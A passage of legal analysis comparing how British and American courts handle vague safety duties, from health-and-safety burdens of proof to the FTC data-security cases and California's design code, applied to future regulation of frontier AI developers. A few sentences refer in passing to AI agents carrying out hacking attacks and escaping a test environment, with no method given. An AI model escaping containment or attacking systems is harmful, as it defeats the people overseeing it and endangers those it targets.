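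Officials in other states have also acted without relying on a frontier AI law. A coalition of attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the testing that led to the breach until it showed that it could test safely, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The demand would have put the burden of proof on the company, as permissioning does, but a letter cannot compel OpenAI to stop. Florida's Attorney General went further and asked a court to halt OpenAI's frontier work unless it had third-party oversight, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports.

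If the California case reaches trial, a judge may have to decide what safeguards a frontier developer should have had, and would have even less statutory guidance than the Commission has under Article 55. OpenAI could settle first, which would leave the question open.

### Britain

Britain has no statute specific to frontier AI developers, but its general laws on data protection and workplace safety apply to them. The government's AI Security Institute tests models with developers' agreement but cannot order a company to change or withdraw one. A British adequacy duty for frontier AI would therefore need new legislation, and judges hearing the first challenge to it would have only cases about other industries to guide them.

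## Challenges to vague duties in British courts

The cases from other industries mostly favour the regulator. British judges have upheld duties as open as keeping people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable" and treating customers fairly. Such duties survive partly because a British court cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, even one that breaches the European Convention on Human Rights. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, the court must interpret a statute compatibly with the Convention if it can. If it cannot, it may only declare the statute incompatible, which leaves it in force. But a court can quash a regulator's own rules, so LC 11, which ONR wrote, has less protection than the same words would have in a statute.

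### What the prosecution has to prove

On 10 January 2003, Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck on a construction site when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw the accident. Investigators found shortcomings but never established the precise cause, according to CMS's *R v Chargot*. After a trial at Preston Crown Court, Riley's employer, Chargot, the principal contractor, Ruttle Contracting, and a director, George Henry Ruttle, were convicted under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 (9SJS's *Chargot Limited* details each charge).

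In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously rejected the defendants' argument that the prosecution should have had to prove exactly what they did wrong. SHP's *Lords' ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008) reports that the prosecution does not have to identify specific acts or omissions. The prosecution must prove that the work exposed somebody to a risk of injury. The defendant must then show that it managed the risk so far as was reasonably practicable.

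This leaves the company to deal with the duty's vagueness, because the prosecutor never has to define how much would have been enough. The company has to propose a standard and persuade the jury that it met it. The charge can also be very general. In a case on the National Archives website, prosecutors accused Electric Gate Services of failing, over some 20 months, to build and install a pair of electric gates in a way that ensured other people's safety so far as was reasonably practicable.

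Defendants have some protection because the risk must be more than fanciful or trivial, a point the Court of Appeal addressed in *R v Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia* (covered in Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine*, 2011). Foreseeability matters too. Several older cases had left it out of "reasonably practicable", but the Court of Appeal took a different approach in *R v HTM*, according to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act*.

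HTM's trial judge also held that the company was entitled to know what it should have done. Its lawyers had asked which precautions the prosecution considered reasonably practicable, and the prosecution had replied that it did not have to tell them. After the ruling, the trial due to start in July 2007 had to begin again the following January (CMS's *R v HTM reasonable practicability examined*). Other courts need not follow the ruling, because it came from one trial judge and predates *Chargot*. An AI developer would ask for the same information.

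### Why the defendant carries the burden

The prosecution normally has to prove every part of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Section 40 of the 1974 Act makes an exception by requiring the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable "to do more than was in ...".

For a while it was unclear how much proof this meant. Under an "evidential" burden, the company would only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution would then have to disprove it. Under a "legal" burden, the company would have to persuade the jury that its case was more likely than not to be right. In May 2002 a Crown Court judge chose the evidential burden in a prosecution of Klockner Moeller, citing the presumption of innocence in Article 6(2) of the Convention (CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions*). If that ruling had stood, prosecutors would have needed to prove beyond reasonable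 doubt that some further precaution was reasonably practicable.

It lasted seven months, until the Court of Appeal held in *R v Davies* (also known as *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*) in December 2002 that section 40 imposes a legal burden. The judges accepted that this made "some inroad into the presumption of innocence", as Henderson Chambers' *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions* (2021) recounts, but found it justified, necessary and proportionate. They reasoned that employers had chosen to engage in the activity, were in charge of it and knew the relevant facts, which a prosecutor might struggle to obtain in a complicated case. The court also noted that a convicted defendant did not face prison.

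Parliament removed that last reason in 2008 by making prison available for many of these offences. In 2021 defendants cited the change when they asked the Court of Appeal to reconsider *Davies*. According to DWF's *Is it time to reverse the burden of section 40*, the court refused because it considered itself bound by the House of Lords' approval of *Davies* in *Chargot*. DWF thought the defendants' arguments compelling. The Supreme Court could still take a different view, but lower courts probably cannot.

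Most of the reasoning in *Davies* applies to a frontier developer. The developer chooses to build the model, controls the training and the safeguards, and holds test results that no outsider has seen. A regulator that had to prove what the developer could have done would depend on the developer for nearly all its evidence.

### Licence conditions are harder to prosecute

These advantages do not fully apply to a nuclear site licence. Section 40 applies to duties to do something "so far as is practicable", "so far as is reasonably practicable" or by the "best practicable means", according to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof*. LC 11 contains none of these phrases, so in a prosecution ONR would probably have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the licensee's emergency arrangements were inadequate. An approved code of practice could shift part of that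 burden to the licensee.

A few licence conditions do include the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", such as LC 34, which requires the licensee to keep radioactive material from leaking. But breaching a licence condition is an offence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, not the 1974 Act, so a court would first have to decide whether section 40 of the 1974 Act or an equivalent provision applied.

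*Chargot* is also less useful here. Sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act require a result, so exposing people to a risk is enough to start the case against a company. LC 11 requires arrangements, and whether a site has had an accident does not prove whether its emergency plans were adequate, so the prosecutor would have to explain what was missing. This may be one reason why EDF and Trillium were convicted under section 3 over the Dungeness B accident, although Trillium held no licence and so could hardly have broken a licence condition.

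If Parliament required AI developers to have "adequate" safeguards without saying who bears the burden of proof, the regulator would have to prove them inadequate. To give the regulator the advantage that HSE has, Parliament would need to make developers prove that their safeguards were adequate.

### How certain a criminal offence must be

Other objections apply regardless of who has the burden of proof. The main one is that nobody should be punished under a law too vague to follow. British courts answered it most fully in a case about a hospital death.

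Sean Phillips, a healthy 31-year-old, had a routine knee operation in Southampton in June 2000. The wound became infected, and he died four days later. Amit Misra and Rajeev Srivastava, two of the doctors looking after him, had failed to recognise that he was seriously ill, despite a high temperature, a racing pulse and low blood pressure. Blood results were available on the hospital computer, but neither doctor looked at them. A jury convicted both of manslaughter by gross negligence.

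On appeal, their lawyers argued that this offence was circular because the jury had to decide whether the negligence was bad enough to be criminal, so a doctor could not know in advance which negligence would count as a crime. They relied on Article 7 of the Convention, which forbids punishing people for something that was not an offence when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has also interpreted the article as requiring the law to define offences clearly.

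In *R v Misra* (2004), Lord Justice Judge dismissed the appeals. He agreed that vague criminal laws are undesirable, and that a conviction would be unsafe if the court had to guess at the ingredients of the offence. But the law has to provide only "sufficient rather than absolute certainty". People must be able to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, with professional advice if necessary. The judgment quotes the European court's view that many laws are inevitably somewhat vague, partly because they have to keep up with changing circumstances. Lord Justice Judge thought the Convention had added nothing significant to what the common law already required.

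He also distinguished an uncertain offence from an uncertain verdict. Juries regularly decide whether somebody was dishonest, acted in reasonable self-defence or drove far worse than a competent driver would. A lawyer can tell a client what question the jury must answer but cannot promise what the answer will be. That is acceptable as long as the question is clear.

Prosecutors still use *Misra*, which the CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* cites for the elements of the offence. But a 2009 Cambridge lecture, *Medicine, Mistakes and Manslaughter*, objected that gross negligence covers both deliberate violations and momentary slips, which are morally quite different, and proposed recklessness as the minimum level of fault. A developer could raise the same objection to an adequacy duty that treated concealing a dangerous test result and misjudging an ambiguous one as the same offence.

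The House of Lords returned to the question a year later in *R v Rimmington*, which concerned the old common-law offence of public nuisance. It heard the case together with that of Goldstein, who had posted an envelope of salt that people suspected was anthrax. The Weekly Law Reports' *Regina v Rimmington* (2005) includes Article 7 among the issues. Lord Bingham asked whether the law was clear enough for people to know what it forbade before they acted. The Lords decided that public nuisance passed this test, provided that courts kept to its proper definition, and allowed both appeals because neither man's conduct fitted that definition. Baroness Hale, quoted in the case summary *Common Law*, explained that separate harms to individuals do not add up to a common injury. A defendant can therefore win even if the offence survives, because the judges may interpret it narrowly. Leggatt (2026)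 notes in *R v McCafferty and others* that Parliament has since replaced this offence with a statutory one.

For an AI duty, a court would ask roughly whether a developer with competent legal and technical advice could have foreseen, to a reasonable degree, that its conduct might breach the duty. A duty to take adequate measures against the use of a model in cyberattacks would probably pass, because the developer knows what harm it has to prevent and that a court may judge its measures. A duty to make models "adequately safe", without indicating what harm to prevent or to whom, would be more vulnerable, because the court might have to guess what the offence consisted of. Parliament could not avoid the question just by calling the penalty civil, since the European court also considers the penalty's severity and purpose.

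### The banks' challenge to broad principles

A company can also ask a court to rule that a regulator has misused a vague duty, without waiting to be prosecuted. The banks tried this over payment protection insurance (PPI), which was meant to cover loan repayments during illness or unemployment but was of little or no use to many of the customers who bought it.

The regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had eleven general Principles. For example, firms had to "pay due regard" to customers' interests, treat them fairly, and communicate in a way that was "clear, fair and not misleading". The FSA also had detailed rules on selling insurance. In August 2010 it changed its rules on handling complaints and published an open letter listing common failings in PPI sales, which firms had to take into account when they reviewed complaints about past sales. Fountain Court's *FSA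 wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) puts the estimated cost to the industry at between £1.1 billion and £3.2 billion.

The British Bankers' Association (BBA) applied for judicial review, arguing that the FSA was using the Principles for something the law did not allow. It did not argue that the Principles themselves were invalid.

Customers can sue a firm for breaking the FSA's rules, but the statute let the FSA exempt particular rules, and it had exempted the Principles. The banks first argued that Parliament had allowed exemptions because some rules would be too general to give customers legal rights. They said it would make no sense if customers could not sue over a Principle but could still get compensation for its breach by complaining to the firm or the Financial Ombudsman Service.

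Ouseley (2011), in *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority*, rejected this. The exemption only prevented lawsuits. The ombudsman had to decide what was "fair and reasonable", and could hardly do that while ignoring a principle of fair treatment. The Principles' general wording didn't make them unusable either. Some were only broad statements of common-law ideas that courts apply all the time, and the FSA could already fine a firm or seek an injunction for breaching them.

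The banks' other main argument was that a firm that followed the detailed rules had done everything required of it. When a salesperson sold a policy face to face, for example, the rules required a written summary and a spoken reminder to read it. In its letter, the FSA also counted it as a failing if the salesperson did not clearly disclose that a customer who cancelled early would not get a proportionate refund. The banks said that they had trained their staff to follow rules published after a long consultation, and that the FSA could not now use a vague Principle to "contradict or augment" them.

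Ouseley thought this had the relationship backwards. He called the Principles "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added". The rules applied the Principles to particular situations, and nothing in them suggested they were a complete list. The industry had not wanted a complete list, because it would have been long and rigid. An FSA witness had pointed out that no specific rule prohibited selling a policy to someone the seller knew could never claim on it. If the rules were exhaustive, such a sale might be lawful, and firms could design their sales methods around the gap.

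The banks' third argument was that the FSA should have used a separate statutory procedure for widespread mis-selling, which gave firms more safeguards. They lost on that too. They decided not to appeal, according to New Law Journal's *Customer satisfaction* (2011).

The judgment gives regulators a lot of room to make a broad duty specific through guidance. An AI regulator could publish a list of tests that developers should run before release, and still act against a company that passed them all but ignored a danger the tests were not designed to find. It would have to avoid presenting the list as complete, since a court might then hold the regulator to that claim. ONR's inspection guides have a similar role under the licence conditions.

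The ruling has limits, some of which the FSA itself conceded. The FSA accepted that a Principle could not contradict a specific rule, so a regulator should not expect to punish a company for doing exactly what its rules require. It also clarified that a sale with a common failing usually, but not always, breached a Principle or rule, and that firms still had to look at the circumstances. The ombudsman must also explain any decision against a firm that followed the detailed rules.

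The case also supports vague duties less strongly than it may appear to, because it is one High Court judge's decision and the banks did not pursue an argument about legal certainty. Brown, in *Precedent set for how 'priciples-based' regulation*, calls it controversial because it lets a regulator apply high-level principles retrospectively. Ouseley answered that the Principles had applied to insurance sales since 2005, and that the FSA had always told firms the rules were not exhaustive. A new AI regulator could not give that answer if it published its first guidance in June and used it to condemn a release from the previous March.

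### Relying on the standards of the time

Companies have had more success when they followed official guidance that later proved too lenient. Stephanie Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory from 1971 to 1989 and suffered hearing loss from noise of between 85 and 90 decibels (Woods, *Case Comment*, 2011). A 1972 government code of practice treated 90 decibels as the limit, though it acknowledged that lower levels would injure some workers (The WIRH's *Baker v Quantum [2011] UKSC 17* (2020)). Stricter regulations took effect only in 1990.

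The Factories Act 1961 required employers to make workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The dispute was partly about whether "safe" had a fixed meaning. If it did, a factory that damaged people's hearing was unsafe regardless of what anyone believed at the time, and the employer would have to show that it could not reasonably have done more. If safety depended on the standards of the time, the code was a strong defence.

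In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the Supreme Court applied the standards of the time and found for the employers by three votes to two (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2011). It overruled *Larner v British Steel*, a long-standing Court of Appeal decision on the same section (O'Leary, New Law Journal). In *Back to the future?*, Cetnik and Keen (2011) suggest the decision could affect occupational illness claims in general.

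A frontier developer could rely on *Baker* if it had followed a recognised code and somebody later discovered a danger the code didn't cover. The *Chevron* ruling lets a tribunal consider later evidence of whether a risk existed. *Baker* would complement it by stopping a court from applying later expectations of how much risk was acceptable.

But the standard of the time also depends on what the particular company knew. The trial judge in *Baker* had treated some of the larger employers as liable from 1985, five years before the average firm, because they understood the risk better. Under an older test in negligence law, an employer that knows more than most about a danger may have to take more than the usual precautions. Leading AI developers probably know more about their models than whoever wrote the code of practice. A company whose own researchers had warned that a safeguard was failing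 would struggle to defend itself by saying the code did not mention the problem.

The employers in *Baker* could rely on official guidance and the banks in the bankers' case could not, mainly because the authorities had told them different things. The FSA had warned firms that its rules did not cover everything, whereas the 1972 code offered employers a practical limit. An AI regulator would need to be equally clear about whether its own guidance set such a limit.

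### When experts disagree about what is safe

In most of these cases people broadly agreed about the danger, though not about who was to blame. In *Misra*, an expert testified that he would consider failing a third- or fourth-year medical student who missed the infection. Even a defence expert accepted that the readings were plainly abnormal. In *Chargot*, the accident itself was good evidence of a real risk. Customers had made more than 1.5 million complaints about PPI, according to the FSA.

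There is often no such agreement about frontier AI. Suppose a regulator prosecutes a developer because its model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Nobody has used the model for that, and respected scientists disagree about whether its answers would give a novice any real help. Even with a reversed burden, the prosecutor would first have to prove that the risk was more than fanciful, which is the point the scientists dispute. Section 40 is most useful when everybody accepts the danger and the argument is about precautions. That has probably been true of agents escaping from a test environment since the attack on Hugging Face.

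Expert disagreement could also weaken the answer in *Misra* to complaints about vagueness. Juries are used to hearing experts disagree, and this normally affects only the verdict. But if a developer's advisers could not identify any generally accepted way of meeting the duty, they could do little to help it foresee whether its conduct would be an offence. The developer would then argue that the offence itself was uncertain.

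A company that released a powerful model without testing it for dangerous capabilities could not credibly claim that experts were divided over whether its precautions were adequate, because hardly any would defend skipping those tests. The case is harder when a developer chose one of several defensible methods. Under the English negligence case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts is not usually negligent, even if other doctors disagree. Judges might adopt a similar test for AI, but many of the best-qualified experts work for the developers, so the industry could end up setting its own standard.

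The reversed burden might also seem less fair to AI developers. In *Davies* the court thought it reasonable to ask an employer to prove that it had done enough, but there may be no reliable way to prove that for a new kind of model. A court could respond by reducing the burden to an evidential one, as the judge did in the Klockner Moeller case. However, the developer usually has much better evidence than the regulator, and a company that cannot show its precautions are sufficient could have delayed the release.

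British courts would probably uphold a reasonably specific adequacy duty for AI but be cautious about convicting a company over a genuine scientific dispute. The regulator could reduce that difficulty by serving an improvement notice with a detailed schedule before it considers prosecution. A developer that ignored the notice could still argue on appeal that the science was wrong, but could no longer claim that it did not know what the regulator expected.

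## Vagueness, fair notice and free speech in American courts

An American judge can refuse to enforce a statute that violates the Constitution, so a company can challenge an adequacy duty itself. It can argue that it was denied due process, either because nobody could tell what the law forbids or because the regulator punished it under a reading of the law that it had no way of knowing. It can also argue that the duty interferes with speech protected by the First Amendment.

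### The vagueness test for businesses

A law is void for vagueness if it doesn't give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to understand what it prohibits, or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. In *United States v L. Cohen Grocery* (1921), the US Supreme Court struck down a wartime law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, because neither a grocer selling sugar nor a jury had a standard for judging the price.

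Words of degree usually survive vagueness challenges, however. In *Nash v United States* (1913), the Court upheld the criminal ban on undue restraints of trade. Justice Holmes observed that the law is full of cases where a person's fate depends on correctly estimating a matter of degree. The English judges gave much the same answer in *Misra*. In *Johnson v United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a sentencing law but said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to actual conduct.

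Businesses get less protection from vague laws than individuals do. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v Flipside* (1982), a shop near Chicago challenged a local rule that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Supreme Court upheld the rule. It reasoned that business regulation often has a narrow subject, that companies plan ahead and so have reason to read the law first, and that they can often ask the regulator what it means. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is civil, or when the law punishes only people who knew what they were doing. They are strictest when a law might discourage protected speech.

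Most of these factors would count against a frontier developer. It has lawyers, it can ask for clarification, and the penalties under the state frontier AI laws are civil. Speech is the exception, because a developer's vagueness argument would also become stronger if it persuaded a court that its models' output was protected speech.

Some judges doubt that courts should apply a looser vagueness test to businesses. In a separate opinion in *Sessions v Dimaya* (2018), Justice Gorsuch pointed out that civil penalties can be harsher than criminal ones. No majority of the Court has adopted his view.

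A company must also decide how much of the law to challenge. In a "facial" challenge, it asks the court to block a provision for everybody. In an "as-applied" challenge, it asks only that the government not enforce the provision against it in its particular circumstances. *Hoffman Estates* required a facial challenger to show that the law was vague in all its applications. *Johnson* relaxed this by holding that a law can be unconstitutionally vague even if it clearly covers a few cases. But a company whose own conduct plainly breaks the law still has trouble arguing that the law is unclear in other cases. For example, a developer that released a powerful model with no safeguards at all would be poorly placed to argue that "adequate" is too vague.

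### Fair notice of a regulator's reading

A regulation can be clear enough for a court to uphold but not clear enough to support a particular fine. General Electric ran a plant in Georgia that dismantled old transformers containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. Federal rules allowed the company to clean the transformers with a solvent, which it then had to burn. General Electric first distilled the used solvent to recover most of it for reuse, then burned only the concentrated waste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided the rules did not allow this and fined the company $25,000.

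In *General Electric v EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the agency's reading of its own rules but cancelled the fine. For a fine to stand, a company acting in good faith must be able to identify the required standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements. The rules did not clearly forbid distillation, and the agency had struggled to settle on a reading. General Electric still could not go on distilling in the same way once it knew the agency's reading.

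In *FCC v Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court similarly set aside indecency findings against broadcasters because they had no fair notice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had toughened its indecency policy and applied the new version to programmes that had already aired. The findings included a fine of about $1.24 million on ABC and its affiliates for a few seconds of nudity in a police drama. The Court did not strike down the policy itself.

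An AI regulator would therefore be most vulnerable to a fair notice challenge in its first case under any new reading of the duty. A court could overturn a fine for a release that predated the regulator's guidance, even if the guidance was sensible. The English banks, however, lost a comparable argument.

The regulator has an easy remedy, because under *General Electric* an agency can also give notice by telling the company directly, before the violation, how it interprets the law. An American regulator could use something like ONR's enforcement letters to prove that the developer knew the regulator's interpretation.

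### The general duty clause and what the regulator must prove

The closest American equivalent to the British workplace duties is the "general duty" clause in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. It requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the clause.

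Courts have preserved this duty partly by making the government specify what the employer should have done. In *National Realty v OSHRC* (1973), a foreman riding on the side of a loading vehicle jumped when it went off a ramp, and the vehicle killed him. The company had a rule against such rides, and the government argued that the company should have enforced it better. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. overturned the penalty because the government had produced hardly any evidence of what better training or supervision would have involved.

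Under *National Realty*, the government must identify the particular steps the employer should have taken and show that they were feasible and likely to help. British prosecutors, by contrast, need only prove a risk under *Chargot*. An American AI regulator under the *National Realty* rule would have to name a further safeguard, such as a stronger filter or a delayed release, and bring experts to testify that it would have worked. This would be hard if the developer held most of the evidence.

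*National Realty* also limits an industry's ability to set its own standard. The court asked whether safety experts recognise a precaution as feasible, and did not require it to be customary in the industry. A safeguard that researchers had shown to work could count even if no developer had yet adopted it.

*SeaWorld v Perez* (2014) shows how a company's own records can supply fair notice. In February 2010 a killer whale named Tilikum killed the trainer Dawn Brancheau at SeaWorld's park in Florida. OSHA cited the company for letting trainers work too close to killer whales during performances, and the penalty under the general duty clause was eventually $7,000. The requirement to keep trainers behind barriers or at a safe distance during shows mattered far more to SeaWorld.

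SeaWorld argued that the clause had not warned it to do this. Two of the three judges disagreed. The company had written reports of earlier incidents, trained its staff to watch for dangerous behaviour, and already kept trainers further from Tilikum than from other whales. It therefore knew about the hazard and a feasible way to reduce it.

Frontier developers write a great deal about their models' dangers in safety frameworks, test reports and incident reviews. Under the reasoning in *SeaWorld*, a regulator could use these documents to show that a developer recognised a hazard. A developer that feared this might write less down, but California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

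Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now on the Supreme Court, dissented. He thought Congress had not authorised the Department of Labor to remove the risks that are part of a sport or show. He argued that the majority's logic would let the department ban tackling in American football or speeding in motor racing. The majority replied that SeaWorld could still put on shows with whales and had itself stopped letting trainers swim with them during performances.

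In July 2025 the Department of Labor relied on Kavanaugh's dissent when it proposed a rule that would exclude inherently risky professional activities from the clause. A developer might similarly argue that a general safety duty does not give a regulator power to prohibit its main product. Lawmakers could weaken that argument by expressly giving the regulator power to stop a release.

### Why a vague statute can stand and a vague order fall

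Data security is a closer analogy to AI than killer whales are, because the threats change quickly and companies defend against deliberate attackers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no general data-security statute, so it relies on a law that bans "unfair" business practices. Congress has defined a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by other benefits.

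Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, the hackers took payment-card details for more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC sued, alleging that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at critical points. Wyndham asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the FTC had never told companies which security measures the law required.

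In *FTC v Wyndham* (2015), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected Wyndham's argument that it lacked fair notice. Because the court was interpreting the statute itself and owed no deference to the FTC's reading, Wyndham was not entitled to know that reading with "ascertainable certainty". It needed only fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute. A company can weigh the likely harm from poor security against the cost of better security, even if close cases are uncertain. Wyndham's case was not close on the facts alleged, particularly after the second break-in. The FTC had also published a security guide and its complaints against other companies, which helped to show what it considered inadequate. Wyndham settled that December, so no court decided whether its security had been unfair.

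Three years later, a much smaller company, the Atlanta cancer-testing laboratory LabMD, defeated the FTC at a different stage. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file of personal information about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

In *LabMD v FTC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Atlanta assumed that the company's negligence was an unfair practice but still threw out the FTC's order, because it did not require LabMD to stop any particular act or fix any particular defect. The judges imagined the FTC returning to court and alleging that LabMD's security programme lacked some feature. The two sides' experts would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed that feature, and nothing in the order would settle the matter. The court would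 end up managing the company's security through repeated hearings.

An order needs to be more specific than the statute it enforces. When a regulator accuses a company of breaking an open-ended statute, a court can hear evidence and decide what the duty required in that case. But disobeying an order can lead directly to penalties, so the order needs to specify what the company must do. If the regulator copies the statute's wording into the order, the dispute over what the duty requires remains unresolved, and the company faces more serious consequences if it loses.

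The schedule to ONR's Heysham 1 notice would probably pass the *LabMD* test, because a court could examine each group of valves and EDF's reasons for changing or keeping them. The Dungeness A schedule would be much more likely to fail, because it required "committed and resourced" plans that ONR had to find adequate. It looks a lot like the order that LabMD defeated, although the plans would become more precise once ONR had agreed them.

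An American order against an AI developer would therefore be safer from a vagueness challenge if it required a review of every flagged account within 48 hours than if it required reasonable monitoring. Since 2019, the FTC has adapted by listing specific safeguards in its data-security orders, such as access controls, staff training and encryption. But these lists can become outdated, so a developer could comply with an order while attackers used newer methods that the listed safeguards don't address.

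*LabMD* does not bind California's state courts, where the Attorney General is asking for changes to OpenAI's practices. But those courts also require an injunction to be definite enough to obey, so an order requiring only adequate protection of the public would probably fail there too.

### California's Age-Appropriate Design Code

The longest American fight over a duty to assess and reduce risk concerns children's use of the internet. In 2022 California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which took its name and much of its approach from a British code of practice. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California's Kids Code Once Again* (2026), a hostile account, attributes the bill largely to a British baroness. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the Act took effect.

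A district judge blocked the whole Act in September 2023. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit kept only part of that order in place (*Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*). The district judge blocked the whole Act again in 2025 (*Netchoice v. AG California*, N.D. Cal.), and the Ninth Circuit again narrowed the order in March 2026 (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*). All these rulings are preliminary. The judges were deciding whether NetChoice would probably win, and the case has returned to the district court.

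| Duty or ban | Vagueness | Free speech | Position after the 2026 appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report that assesses risks to children, with a plan to mitigate them | Court criticised the wording but did not decide on this ground | Probably unconstitutional (2024) | Blocked |
| Limits on four uses of children's data | Probably too vague (2026) | District judge thought NetChoice unlikely to win | Blocked |
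| Ban on manipulative design ("dark patterns") | Probably too vague (2026) | District judge thought NetChoice unlikely to win | Blocked |
| Estimate users' ages with "a reasonable level of certainty", or protect everyone as a child | District judge thought NetChoice unlikely to win | Undecided; the evidence was too thin | No longer blocked |
| The whole Act, through its definition of which services it covers | Not decided | Undecided; the evidence was too thin | No longer blocked as a whole |

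The appeals court's decision to block the duty to write risk reports is the most worrying result for AI regulation. The duty required companies to "assess and mitigate" risks to children from their handling of data, and the European AI Act uses nearly the same verbs for systemic risk. The court decided that the duty regulated speech because the reports had to consider harmful content, among other factors. The state was in effect making companies give an opinion on whether material was bad for children and then reduce children's exposure to it.

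A duty to assess whether a model helps people build weapons differs in that it concerns a physical danger, and the government could support its case with laboratory tests and experts. But the model's help consists largely of words, so a developer could still argue that the assessment depends on content. In *X Corp. v Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A duty to report test results or break-ins would be easier to defend than a duty to express a view on a disputed danger.

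The Ninth Circuit's main vagueness objection was to the Act's description of the harm companies had to avoid. The Act barred them from using a child's data in a way they had reason to know was "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The state gave examples such as connecting a child with an abuser. The court replied that the difficult cases were lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, and that the Act gave no guidance on those. A company with millions of young users could also be liable for the reaction of a single child.

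California's lawyers argued that courts already use "the best interests of the child" in custody cases. The judges answered that a family court studies one child's circumstances, whereas a company would have to decide in advance what was best for all children. The "reason to know" requirement did not cure the vagueness, because a company cannot have reason to know of a harm that the law has not defined. Penalties could reach $2,500 per affected child, or $7,500 for intentional violations.

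By contrast, the words "reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks" survived. They are a clear example of an adequacy duty, and even the district judge who blocked the whole Act was not persuaded that they were vague. Laws seem safer from vagueness challenges when they leave open how much a company must do than when they leave open what it must prevent. A duty to take adequate measures against cyberattacks would therefore have an advantage over a duty to avoid material detriment to the public.

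The British code also does more to define harm. Under it, companies should not use children's data in ways that have been shown to harm children's well-being, or that go against industry codes or official advice. A company can look up those codes and that advice, much as a nuclear licensee can look up relevant good practice. California's law left out most of this guidance.

NetChoice's victory in 2024 also removed a useful protection for companies. The Act originally gave them 90 days to correct a violation after a written warning, rather like an improvement notice. The court blocked that provision too because it could not separate the provision's wording from the duty to write reports. It has not yet decided whether the rest of the Act can stand without the blocked provisions.

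The appeals court issued its mandate on 3 April 2026, which brought many of the other duties into effect (Pozza, Stewart and colleagues, 2026, *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated*). These include rules on age estimates, default privacy settings and notices that children can understand. Both sides have claimed success. NetChoice says five of the six substantive provisions it challenged are still blocked. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief in support of the state, points out in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the court has twice lifted most of the block on the Act. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) describes a narrower injunction that still covers several of the most consequential provisions, which is probably fairer to both sides.

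Facial challenges on free-speech grounds have become harder since *Moody v NetChoice* (2024). The Supreme Court now requires challengers to show everything a law covers and compare its unconstitutional applications with its legitimate ones. NetChoice had not explained which services the California Act covered or how they worked. As-applied challenges also need evidence. Biometric Update's *Mississippi age checks survive court challenge as Indiana hits VPN limits* reports that an appeals court lifted an order protecting nine of NetChoice's members because NetChoice had not shown that Mississippi's law was unconstitutional for each of their sites.

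Judges also distinguish a broad law from a vague one. Biometric Update's *Court lifts block on Ohio's age assurance law for social media* reports that when NetChoice lost an appeal over the law, Judge Alice Batchelder wrote that "a statute is not vague just because it has a wide berth". A court would probably give the same answer to a frontier developer that complained of having to guard against every kind of serious misuse.

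### Whether a release licence would be a prior restraint

A law that requires permission before speaking is a "prior restraint", and American courts presume such laws unconstitutional. Courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to punishment afterwards, because a censor can stop the public from ever hearing the speech. If releasing an AI model counts as speech, a nuclear-style licence for each release could be challenged as a prior restraint.

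The best precedent for developers comes from cases about encryption software. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a munition, so the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish his program online. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint on scientific expression. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

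Courts have also allowed the government to regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order addressed the program's function. A model's weights are billions of numbers that no human reads for their ideas, so they look more functional than Bernstein's source code. A developer that keeps its weights secret and sells access to the model is even further from publishing anything.

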